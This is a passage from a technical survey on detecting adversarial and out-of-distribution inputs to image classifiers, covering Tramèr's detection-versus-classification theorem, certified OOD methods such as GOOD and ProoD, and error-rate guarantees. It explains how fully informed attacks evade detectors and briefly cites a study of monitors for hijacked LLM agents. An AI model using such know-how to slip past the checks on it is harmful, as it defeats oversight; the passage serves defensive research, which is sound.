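A developer should begin with strong attacks aimed only at the classifier, since a detector that fails these needs no further testing. The developer should then try an attack designed for that detector by someone who knows all its details. Carlini and Wagner recommend this even for systems whose details will stay secret, and their results with substitute networks support the advice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far add that researchers should check that every altered image stays within the stated limit and fools the classifier, because a broken attack can make a defence look good.

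The test should cover several attacks, including some the detector was not trained on, and more than one way of measuring the size of an alteration. The verifier's results under the two kinds of limit show how much the choice of measure can matter. The test should also include data more complex than MNIST, because several detectors that worked on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10. Publishing the code lets other people try to break the detector, but Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the developers had not released their code.

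If an attack succeeds only with greater effort, researchers should report how much more effort it took. To evade the detector NIC, a fully informed attacker needed alterations 1.4 times as large on MNIST and 1,200 times as much computing time. The added effort could deter someone who has to attack many images, but not someone who needs only one.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of ordinary inputs. Even that rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million ordinary inputs daily. When set to reject 1% of ordinary inputs, the 2026 verifier catches 22% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 that target it directly, about half as many as at its normal setting.

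## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

If computing time doesn't matter, detecting an attack is only slightly easier than classifying the altered image correctly. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting attacks of a given size is about as hard as correctly classifying attacks of half that size. Many researchers had expected a larger difference, because a detector only has to flag an altered image, while a hardened classifier has to identify what the image showed before the attack.

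### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem compares two error rates. For an ordinary classifier, the robust risk at distance ε is the share of images for which some input within distance ε, including the image itself, gets the wrong label. For a classifier with a detector, the robust risk with detection is the share of images for which at least one of these is true:

- The system rejects or mislabels the unaltered image.
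- The system accepts and mislabels some input within distance ε.

Rejecting an altered image never counts as an error here, but rejecting an unaltered one always does, so a system that rejects everything has a risk of 100%. Suppose a system rejects or mislabels 5 of 100 unaltered images, and an attacker can alter 15 of the other 95 so that the system accepts and mislabels them. Its robust risk with detection is 20%, so its robust accuracy with detection is 80%.

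Tramèr turns any such system into a classifier that never rejects. Its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the original system's robust risk with detection at ε. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the original system and returns the label if the system accepts the input.
2. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and returns that label.
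3. If there is no such input, it guesses.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which states that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Take an image *x* on which the original system makes no error at distance ε, and let an attacker change it to *z*, at most ε/2 away. Any input *w* that the classifier uses lies within ε/2 of *z*, so

distance(*x*, *w*) ≤ distance(*x*, *z*) + distance(*z*, *w*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

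The system never accepts and mislabels an input within ε of *x*, so *w* has the right label. The search always finds an accepted input, because the system accepts *x*, which lies within ε/2 of *z*. The classifier can therefore fail only on images where the original system also fails.

For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with class A at 0, class B at 10, and ε = 8. An attacker can move A to any point from −8 to 8, and B to any point from 2 to 18. A point from 2 to 8 could have come from either class, so an error-free detector must reject them all. It must also accept 0 as A and 10 as B.

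Suppose an attacker moves A from 0 to 3. The detector rejects 3, so the classifier searches from −1 to 7. The detector rejects everything from 2 to 7, and any point it accepts below 2 must have the label A, so the search returns A. If the attacker moves B to 6, the search covers 2 to 10 and finds only points above 8, which have the label B. The same reasoning works for any move of up to 4.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender transmits every binary digit five times, the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. The receiver can detect up to four flipped digits, since it takes five to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only two. It corrects them by choosing the nearest valid message, much as the classifier searches for a nearby accepted input.

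### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction turns a classifier into a detector by rejecting every input that has another input within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves an image by up to ε and the detector accepts it with a wrong label, the classifier must give that same wrong label to every input within ε/2 of the altered image, including the point halfway back to the original. That point is also within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier was not robust on this image. The detector's robust risk with detection at ε is therefore at most the classifier's robust risk at ε/2.

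Converting a classifier into a detector this way lowers its accuracy on clean images. On the line, a classifier with its boundary at 5 becomes a detector that rejects everything between 1 and 9. If some members of class A were at 2, the classifier would label them correctly but the detector would reject them. In general, the detector's accuracy on clean images equals the classifier's accuracy under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's review has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. As a detector, it would resist attacks at 16/255 but correctly label only 75.28% of clean images.

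*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slow search with a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change. If the gap between the top two logits can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, then an image pushed into a wrong class can have a gap of at most 1. A detector that rejects every image with a gap of 1 or less therefore catches all such attacks, but it also rejects clean images with gaps that small.

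For a standard CIFAR-10 network and attacks with a total size up to 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the network on attacked images reduced that rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Nobody has a useful overall limit for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one near each input. On the standard network, their detectors caught every attack in the test, but the formal guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them.

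### A check on published claims

Suppose one research team reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and another reports 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. When Tramèr was writing, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so researchers would have treated the first claim as a possible breakthrough. The second claim implies the first if computing time is ignored, though it might have seemed more modest.

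Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. Most of the papers did not report robust risk with detection, so he estimated an upper limit on it by adding the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one detector from 2021, these were 20%, 19% and 5%. They add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% against CIFAR-10 attacks of total size 4. The best classifier at size 2 reached 10%.

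Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the best then known. They include several detectors that later attacks broke:

| Detector | Dataset | Attack limit ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues' density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in total | 43% | 36% |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel value | 81% | 59% |
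| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 per pixel value | 96% | 85% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 in total | 67% | 54% |

The implied figures assume that the attacks in each paper were close to the worst possible. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and some of the detectors' developers never claimed more than that. The comparison doesn't prove any particular claim false, since a detector could be a breakthrough. But a developer who believes theirs is one should be prepared to defend the implied claim about classification too.

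The record for robust accuracy has changed since 2022. The leaderboard that Bunzel reviewed tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, not 4/255. Its most robust classifier's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between 75.28% and 93.6%, so it is unclear how far 90% would exceed the present record. A detector with more than 75.28% robust accuracy at 16/255 would clearly imply a new record at 8/255.

Certified defences, whose robust accuracy researchers can prove, fit the factor of two closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255. When the distances double to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures are 33% and 32%.

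### How much computing time matters

The search in the first construction is far too slow for a deep network, because there are astronomically many inputs within ε/2 and no known method reliably finds one that the detector accepts. A fast detector could therefore exist even if no equally robust fast classifier does. Tramèr argues that this gap between detection and classification is probably small, because more computing has not so far produced much more robust image classifiers. Their robustness seems to be limited mainly by a shortage of training data, and neither construction needs more data. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on attacked images can classify every attacked training image correctly, but they do much worse on new ones.

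Newer theory weakens this argument for some tasks. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed tasks with many valid answers per question, where computing after the question arrives provably makes a defence stronger. Roughly, if training takes a trillion steps, about a million more at the time of answering can protect against attackers with a trillion steps of their own. No fixed model trained for the same number of steps can do this. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and purpose-built tasks, so it shows that extra computation can improve robustness in principle but is little evidence about photographs.

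### The price of rejecting small changes

Robust risk with detection counts rejecting any altered image as a success, even if the change is too small to matter. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives an example on handwritten digits. A system called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But for 99.3% of test images, it rejected at least one version changed by no more than 0.02 per pixel. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering could exploit this, and harmless noise might sometimes cause rejections too.

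Chen and colleagues therefore require correct labels for small changes and allow rejection only for larger ones. For two classes, they extend the reverse construction to this case. A system that may reject any image altered by up to 8/255 needs a classifier robust at 4/255. If it must correctly label changes of up to 2/255, the classifier must be robust at 5/255, and if it may never reject, at 8/255. Rejection thus helps less as the requirements become more realistic.

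Rejection may help more if the system can study the test inputs before it answers. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the reverse construction to design a method that adapts its classifier to a batch of unlabelled, possibly altered inputs. Its robust accuracy with rejection was 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they compare with 66.6% for the best classifier that never rejects. But Tramèr's theorem suggests comparing it with a classifier at 4/255, where the record was already about 79%. This second comparison is rough, because the theorem concerns systems that stay fixed during the attack.

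The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of a sticker or patch on an image does not obey it. Two small patches applied in turn can cover opposite corners of a picture, but a single patch that covers both corners has to be much larger than the two together. Tramèr left open whether a similar result holds for patch attacks.

### Guarantees for OOD inputs

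The theorem doesn't apply to an OOD image of a new class, since there is no correct label to recover. But an attacker can alter such an image so that the detector accepts it, and several researchers have tried to rule this out with certified OOD detection. They compute an upper limit on the network's confidence (its MSP) that holds for every input within a given distance of an OOD image. If the limit is below the detector's threshold, no alteration within that distance can get the image accepted.

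Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, introduced the first such method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). It models the densities of ID images and of a broad collection of outliers, each as a sum of Gaussian clouds, and combines them with the classifier's softmax values. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common and there are *K* classes,

confidence in a class = (softmax value × ID density + (1/*K*) × OOD density) / (ID density + OOD density)

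The outlier clouds are wider than the in-distribution clouds, so they dominate far from the data, and the confidence in every class approaches 1/*K*. This prevents confidence from growing with distance from the data.

The same formula gives a limit for a whole region. Within distance *R* of an image, no input can be more than *R* closer to the centre of an ID cloud than the image is, or more than *R* further from the centre of an outlier cloud. These distances give the highest possible ID density and the lowest possible OOD density. If *r* is the first divided by the second,

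highest confidence ≤ (1/*K*) × (1 + *K* × *r*) / (1 + *r*)

With ten classes and *r* = 0.01, the limit is 10.9%, barely above the minimum of 10%.

For each of 200 random noise images, Meinke and Hein found a surrounding region where CCU's confidence provably stays below 11% on CIFAR-10. They then searched these regions for inputs that would fool MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and outlier exposure. For each of these detectors, every region contained an input that it scored as more in-distribution than a typical CIFAR-10 image. But noise is the easiest kind of OOD input, and the Gaussian mixtures CCU uses are too crude to give useful bounds near photographs.

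### Following intervals through a network

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) obtains limits near photographs with a method called GOOD. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker could choose from and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. Suppose a unit doubles one input and subtracts another, where the first ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. The unit's highest value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, and its lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

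The limits on the differences between logits at the last layer also limit the confidence. With ten logits, if none can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9 × *e*⁻¹), or 23.2%. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, because the method combines extreme values that may never occur together. In an ordinary network they quickly become too wide to be useful, so GOOD trains the network on outliers to keep them narrow.

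For one CIFAR-10 classifier and a photograph of a chimpanzee, Bitterwolf and colleagues guaranteed that confidence would stay below 22.7% for every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value, or about 2.5/255. To summarise many images, they report a guaranteed AUROC, calculated from the upper limit on each OOD image's confidence. No attack of the stated size can push the real AUROC below this value. A house-number classifier with 96.3% accuracy had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% on CIFAR-10 photographs with changes of up to 0.03.

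Results were much weaker when the ID and OOD images were more alike. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the preferred version of GOOD had an AUROC of 85.6% on unaltered images but a guaranteed AUROC of only 42.3%. Applying the training penalty to all outliers, instead of the easiest 80%, raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but lowered the AUROC on unaltered images to 70.0%.

GOOD also restricts the classifier to fairly shallow networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by certifying a small separate network that estimates the probability *q* that an input is ID. Their method, ProoD, combines it with any classifier:

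confidence in a class = *q* × softmax value + (1 − *q*) × (1/*K*)

A softmax value is at most 1, so limiting *q* limits the confidence, whatever the classifier does. With ten classes and *q* at most 0.2, the confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

Meinke and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD images and changes of up to 0.01:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
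|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD loses almost no accuracy, and its limits are tight, since its last two figures are close. On a version of ImageNet with nine kinds of animal, its guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% for flowers and 67.4% for aircraft. These guarantees are far better than none, but 53.3% is still close to guessing. Meinke and colleagues also found that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful guarantee on FPR@95, so there is no proof that the detector would reject a meaningful share of the altered OOD images at that threshold.

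### A limit on confidence is not a limit on error

For chimpanzees, the network's confidence stays below 22.7%, but every label it can give is wrong, so its error rate is 100%. This confidence guarantee is useful because a detector can reject inputs with such low scores, but it doesn't establish how many of the accepted answers are correct.

CCU and ProoD don't correct labels either. They mix the classifier's softmax values with a uniform distribution, which never changes the top class. If the classifier confidently calls an ordinary dog a cat and the ID estimate is high, the combined system makes the same mistake with nearly the same confidence. ProoD's certificates also don't cover attacks on ID images, so an altered image of a panda could still be classified as a gibbon.

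The certified classifier's 39% at 4/255 means that, for at least 39% of the labelled test images, no change within that limit can produce a wrong label. Researchers can count these images because they know the correct labels. The resulting bound on the error rate applies to images from the same distribution and to changes up to that size.

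## What does a detector's verdict say about accuracy?

A detector accepts an input because the input's score is similar to those of familiar inputs, but the user wants to know whether the classifier's label is right. Familiar inputs often get correct labels, but the classifier can mislabel them, and it can also label unfamiliar inputs correctly. Acceptance is therefore some reason to trust a label, but it doesn't establish how often the classifier mislabels accepted inputs, even if the detector never mistakes an unfamiliar input for a familiar one.

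### Familiar inputs and correct answers

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use the example of a classifier that labels every photograph "ape" or "bear". All four combinations of familiarity and correctness can occur:

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ape like those in the training data, labelled "ape" | Another such ape, labelled "bear" |
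| Unfamiliar input | An ape of a kind missing from the training data, labelled "ape" | A meerkat or a house number, labelled "bear" |

A perfect OOD detector would accept every familiar input (top row) and reject every unfamiliar one (bottom row). It would therefore accept the wrong label for the familiar ape and discard the correct label for the unfamiliar ape. If every unfamiliar input belonged to a new class, like the meerkat, the detector would discard no correct answers, but it would still accept the errors on familiar inputs.

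A classifier can label many unfamiliar inputs correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 photographs until a classifier's accuracy dropped by about 13%. The classifier still labelled more than 80% of the brightened photographs correctly, so a detector that rejected them all would discard at least four right answers for every wrong one.

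Detection doesn't always get easier as a classifier becomes more accurate. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. The detectors' average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original training method, then fell slightly as newer methods raised accuracy further.

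### The error rate among accepted inputs

Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD. Let *a* be the share of each group that the detector accepts, and *e* the classifier's error rate on the accepted inputs of that group. An ID input ends up as an accepted error with probability (1 − π) × *a*(ID) × *e*(ID), and an OOD input with probability π × *a*(OOD) × *e*(OOD). Dividing their sum by the share of all inputs that the detector accepts gives

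error rate among accepted inputs = [(1 − π) × *a*(ID) × *e*(ID) + π × *a*(OOD) × *e*(OOD)] / [(1 − π) × *a*(ID) + π × *a*(OOD)]

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and the classifier mislabels 3% of those. The detector also accepts 30% of OOD inputs, which all belong to new classes, so every label is wrong. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the detector accepts 9,405 ID inputs, including 282 errors, and 30 OOD inputs. In total, 312 of the 9,435 accepted inputs have wrong labels, or 3.3%. Changing only the share of OOD inputs gives:

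| OOD share of all inputs | Error rate among accepted inputs | Share of alarms caused by OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 12% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 61% |
| 50% | 26% | 93% |

All three rows have the same classifier, detector, AUROC and FPR@95, but the error rate varies by a factor of eight.

When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms are false, because even a small share of the many ID inputs outnumbers the OOD inputs the detector catches. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector rejects 70 OOD inputs and 495 ID inputs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports a real case from 2026, in which a detector of attacks on AI agents had an AUROC of 87.9%. When 2% of the recorded runs contained successful attacks, it still raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs chosen to be hard to tell from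 attacks.

### What developers can measure

An attacker's altered inputs belong with the OOD inputs in this calculation, because the rates measured on ordinary ID data don't apply to them. Developers know some of the quantities much better than others:

| Quantity | What a benchmark provides | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and error rates for ID inputs | Good estimates, from labelled test data | Nothing, for inputs the attacker leaves alone |
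| Share of OOD or altered inputs | Nothing | Can send as many as the system allows |
| Acceptance rate for those inputs | Estimates for the datasets and attacks tested | Can push it towards 100% |
| Error rate on those inputs | 100% for new classes, otherwise an estimate for each shift tested | Can push it to 100% by sending only inputs that fool the classifier |

The proportion of OOD images in a benchmark only reflects how many its designers collected. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) point out that developers can decide how much each kind of mistake matters to them, but have no control over the share of OOD inputs in deployment and probably know very little about it. Fang and colleagues note that developers can't learn this share from ID data either.

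In the tests of the 2026 verifier, MSP accepted 99% of the successful attacks aimed at it. At that acceptance rate, if 10% of inputs came from an attacker who knows the detector, the error rate in the example would be 13% instead of 6.3%. If half did, the error rate would be more than 50%.

A limit on the share of OOD inputs would also limit the error rate. If at most 1% of inputs are OOD, the error rate in the example is at most 4.0%, even if the detector accepts all of them and the classifier gets them all wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, treats alarms in the same way. It combines guaranteed detection and false alarm rates with a minimum share of failures to get a minimum share of alarms that are genuine. In both cases, the limit on the share of OOD inputs or failures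 has to come from outside the detector.

### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is a stand-in for the real task of rejecting wrong answers, which they call out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, so two classifiers trained on the same data usually have different scopes. Researchers can test existing detectors on OMS detection by checking whether they reject the inputs that the classifier mislabels.

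To measure how much difference this makes, they took two existing classifiers for each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and combined each collection with nine kinds of OOD data, giving 54 tests. Three kinds contained new classes, three were altered by brightness, blur or pixelation, and three were altered by attacks. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true origin of every image.

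Even when the OOD images came from new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests. All the missed errors were on ID images. With the other kinds of OOD data, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

That 7% depends on the mix of ID and OOD images in the tests. If a classifier mislabels 3% of ID inputs and only 1% of inputs are OOD, a perfect OOD detector catches about 25% of all errors. The share rises to 97% if half the inputs are OOD. A test set with many OOD images can therefore make OOD detection look much more useful against errors than it would be where such inputs are rare.

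Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that they ranked differently on OOD detection than on OMS detection. One of the six accepts an input if its features lie within the ranges seen in training. They improved this detector by computing the ranges without the training images that the classifier mislabels, which are often outliers and widen the ranges. It then caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and 68% of its alarms were real errors, as before.

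Jaeger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by averaging the error rate among accepted inputs over all levels of coverage. MSP, or a version of it averaged over several randomised runs, was the best or nearly the best score on ordinary test data and on every shift except new classes. With a vision transformer on wildlife photographs, the average error rate was 8.6% with MSP and 18.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better when CIFAR-10 images served as new classes for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with 21.9% against 23.8% for MSP.

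They also found that rounding can lower MSP's measured performance. In 32-bit arithmetic, very high softmax values round to exactly 1, so the detector cannot rank them. Switching to 64-bit raised MSP's AUROC for detecting the transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published comparisons may therefore have underrated MSP.

Energy has the same weakness that Yang and colleagues found in the maximum logit. Xia and Bouganis compared energy with MSP on a ResNet-50 that sorts images into 200 ImageNet classes. Energy separated ID images from photographs of plants and animals better than MSP did, but it did so by scoring misclassified ID images more like correctly classified ones. Energy's AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions on ID images was 82%, compared with 90% for MSP.

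A system can also use two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept an input only if it passes both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) used one score for familiarity and another, such as MSP, for correctness. Adding a familiarity score to MSP helped considerably with far-OOD images but only slightly with near-OOD ones.

### A runway detector and its monitors

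Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, counted the errors that detectors caught, the errors they missed and the answers they wrongly rejected for a network that locates the runway in images of a landing. Without a detector, the network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images.

The OOD detector rejects an image if its brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training images. It rejected both misclassified images, which made up 4.1% of all images, and correctly classified ones, which made up 15.0%. By these figures, the error rate among accepted images was 19.9%, hardly lower than without the detector, because the rejected images were only slightly more likely to be misclassified than the rest.

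Two further checks, one on the aircraft's position and angle and one on the network's logits, raised the share of errors caught to almost half. Together, the three checks also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of all images, and 17.7% of the accepted answers were still wrong. When a small amount of random noise was added to the images, the OOD detector rejected nearly all of them, although the network was right on 68%. Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejections of such images because noise and fog are rare in practice, but they consider the overall loss of correct answers too high for safety-critical use.

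Counting errors helps in choosing between detectors, but it doesn't supply the missing quantities. An error rate measured on these landing images applies to other landings only if they resemble the test images and the various conditions occur about as often as they do in the test set.

### What a warning is worth without an error rate

A detector can still be useful when nobody can state the error rate. If the classifier is wrong more often on rejected inputs than on accepted ones, the detector lowers the error rate of the answers the system gives. In the worked example, suppose the classifier would also mislabel 3% of the ID inputs that the detector rejects. Without the detector, the error rate would be 4.0%, 12.7% or 51.5%, depending on the OOD share. With it, the rate is 3.3%, 6.3% or 26%, so the detector helps whichever share applies.

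An alarm can also trigger a safer action. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) models a car that takes avoiding action if either its classifier or its OOD detector raises an alarm. Risk is the sum, over all dangerous events, of probability times severity. If an unnecessary manoeuvre does little harm compared with a collision, even a detector with many false alarms may reduce this risk.

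Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, put illustrative prices on such a decision. Their example is a network that outlines polyps, growths in the bowel, on images from an endoscope. These are the costs per patient:

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The network is right and nobody reviews the image | $635 |
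| The network is wrong and nobody reviews the image | $6,735 |
| A clinician reviews an image the network would have got right | $1,955 |
| A clinician reviews an image the network would have got wrong | $1,905 |

Reviewing a flagged image costs an extra $1,320 if the network was right and saves $4,830 if it was wrong, so review saves money on average if the network is wrong on more than about 21% of flagged images. With the detector in the worked example, the network would be wrong on only about 15% of flagged images if 1% of inputs were OOD, and review would lose money. If 10% were OOD, it would be wrong on about 62%, and review would save money. A hospital therefore needs a rough idea of how common OOD images are to make this decision, but not an exact error rate.

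In the polyp simulation, a system without a detector became more expensive than having a clinician review every image once about 40% of the images were OOD. With a detector that called in a clinician, this happened only at about 90%.

### Estimating accuracy from the alarms

The main proposal of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues is to estimate the OOD share during use, from how often the detector raises an alarm. The raw frequency is misleading because some alarms are false and some OOD inputs cause none. If both rates are known, a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives

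estimated OOD share = (share of inputs that cause an alarm − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detector in the worked example flags 70% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. If it flags 11.5% of recent inputs, the estimated OOD share is (11.5% − 5%) / (70% − 5%) = 10%. The classifier's accuracy on all inputs is then

accuracy = (1 − OOD share) × accuracy on ID inputs + OOD share × accuracy on OOD inputs

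If 10% of inputs are OOD, and the model has 97% accuracy on ID inputs and 0% on OOD inputs, its estimated overall accuracy is 87.3%. A more detailed estimate also accounts for whether the detector flagged each input, so it can include rejections and their penalties. The system repeats the estimate as new inputs arrive. Using only the latest inputs makes the estimate respond faster to changes but less precise.

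Tests of the method used five image collections to simulate streams of images with different OOD shares. A classifier trained on pictures of objects in one kind of setting was right on 94% of new pictures from that setting but only 24% to 27% of pictures from other settings. The method's accuracy estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true value.

The usual alternative is to assume that the accuracy measured on ID data still holds. When few inputs were OOD, this assumption worked about as well as the new method. As the OOD share rose, the new method became much more accurate than the assumption, often by a factor of ten or more. Its estimates of the OOD share were usually within 10 percentage points of the true value if the detector's success rates on ID and OOD inputs averaged above about 75%.

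The method estimates the detection rate and the classifier's accuracy on OOD inputs from labelled OOD examples, assuming that later OOD inputs will resemble them. On the polyp images, accuracy was 71% and 74% on two outside collections but 33% on a third. If a developer assumed 74% accuracy and every image then came from the third collection, the estimate would be 41 points too high, even with a perfect detector.

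A wrong detection rate causes a similar problem, which we couldn't notice from the number of alarms. Suppose 11.5% of inputs cause an alarm, as before, but the detector catches only 50% of the new OOD inputs instead of 70%. The true OOD share is then 14.4%, and the error rate among accepted inputs is 10.9% instead of 6.3%.

An attacker can make the accuracy estimate too high. If one input in ten is an attack that the detector always accepts, alarms drop to 4.5% of inputs, below the normal false alarm rate. The estimated OOD share is then slightly negative, which a developer would read as zero. The accuracy estimate therefore stays at 97%, even though at least 10% of the answers are wrong.

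The estimate also assumes that the OOD share stays about the same while the system collects alarms. Many of the tests used batches of images that were entirely ID or entirely OOD, which is more realistic for video than for a service with many unrelated users. With mixed batches, the errors were much larger, and judging images one at a time worked better. Run-time estimation is therefore useful for noticing that accuracy has probably fallen, but it has no guaranteed margin of error.

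### Rare failures behind a low average

Even a correct error rate can hide the most serious mistakes, because it counts every mistake equally. Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that average OOD risk conceals rare events with serious consequences, and that a single one can destroy trust in a model. Vasiliuk proposes using the expected maximum risk instead, which is how bad the worst case is likely to be within a limited number of inputs. This depends on how many inputs the model processes and how common OOD inputs are.

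In the worked example with 1% OOD inputs, each input has a 0.3% chance of being OOD and accepted. The chance of at least one such input is 26% after 100 inputs and 95% after 1,000. Those 1,000 inputs would produce about 28 accepted errors on ID inputs and 3 on OOD inputs. If an error on an OOD input does 100 times as much harm as one on an ID input, the 3 OOD errors account for more than 90% of the total harm.

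If all errors are equally harmful, the 28 errors matter more. Vasiliuk found that in-distribution errors often dominate the overall risk on common image benchmarks, and recommended working on in-distribution performance once a model is robust enough to out-of-distribution inputs.

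## What would it take to put a number on accuracy?

Any estimate of the error rate on new inputs depends on an assumption that connects them to labelled data. If both come from the same distribution, a few thousand labelled inputs are enough to estimate the error rate of any network. If the distribution may change, developers also need unlabelled examples of the new inputs and some limit on how the labels can change. Some guarantees hold even for test inputs chosen by an attacker, but so far they are useful only for classifiers much simpler than deep networks.

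### A guaranteed error rate from held-out data

Suppose a selective classifier accepts 1,000 labelled inputs that the developer held out from training, and classifies all of them correctly. Its true error rate on accepted inputs could still be above zero. If that rate is *b*, the chance of 1,000 correct answers is (1 − *b*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *b* is about 0.3%. A classifier with a higher error rate would get all 1,000 right less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.3%. With no errors on 100 inputs, the bound would be about 3%, and with ten errors on 1,000, about 1.7%.

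Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used this kind of bound to let a user choose the error rate in advance. Their algorithm searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target:

1. It sorts the held-out inputs by a confidence score, such as MSP, and tries a threshold in the middle.
2. It counts the errors among the accepted inputs and computes the bound.
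3. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise it tries a higher one.
4. It repeats this, halving the range each time.

With 5,000 held-out inputs, the search takes 13 steps. Each step is another chance for a lucky sample to make a bad threshold look good, so the algorithm divides the permitted probability of failure equally among the steps. In the example with no errors in 1,000, a ten-step search would raise the bound from 0.3% to 0.53%.

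They tested the method on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using half of about 50,000 labelled images to set the threshold and the other half to check it. Each guarantee has 99.9% confidence:

| Guaranteed error rate | Measured error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 87% |

The classifier could guarantee a 2% error rate with 59% coverage if an answer counted as correct whenever the right label was among the network's top five. On CIFAR-10, an older network guaranteed a 1% error rate with 79% coverage.

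The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score lowers coverage. When the ImageNet classifier classified 60% of the images, MSP gave an error rate of about 10%, while a score based on dropout gave more than 20%. The bound applies to the average error rate over all accepted inputs, so a rare class can have a much higher error rate.

### Conformal prediction

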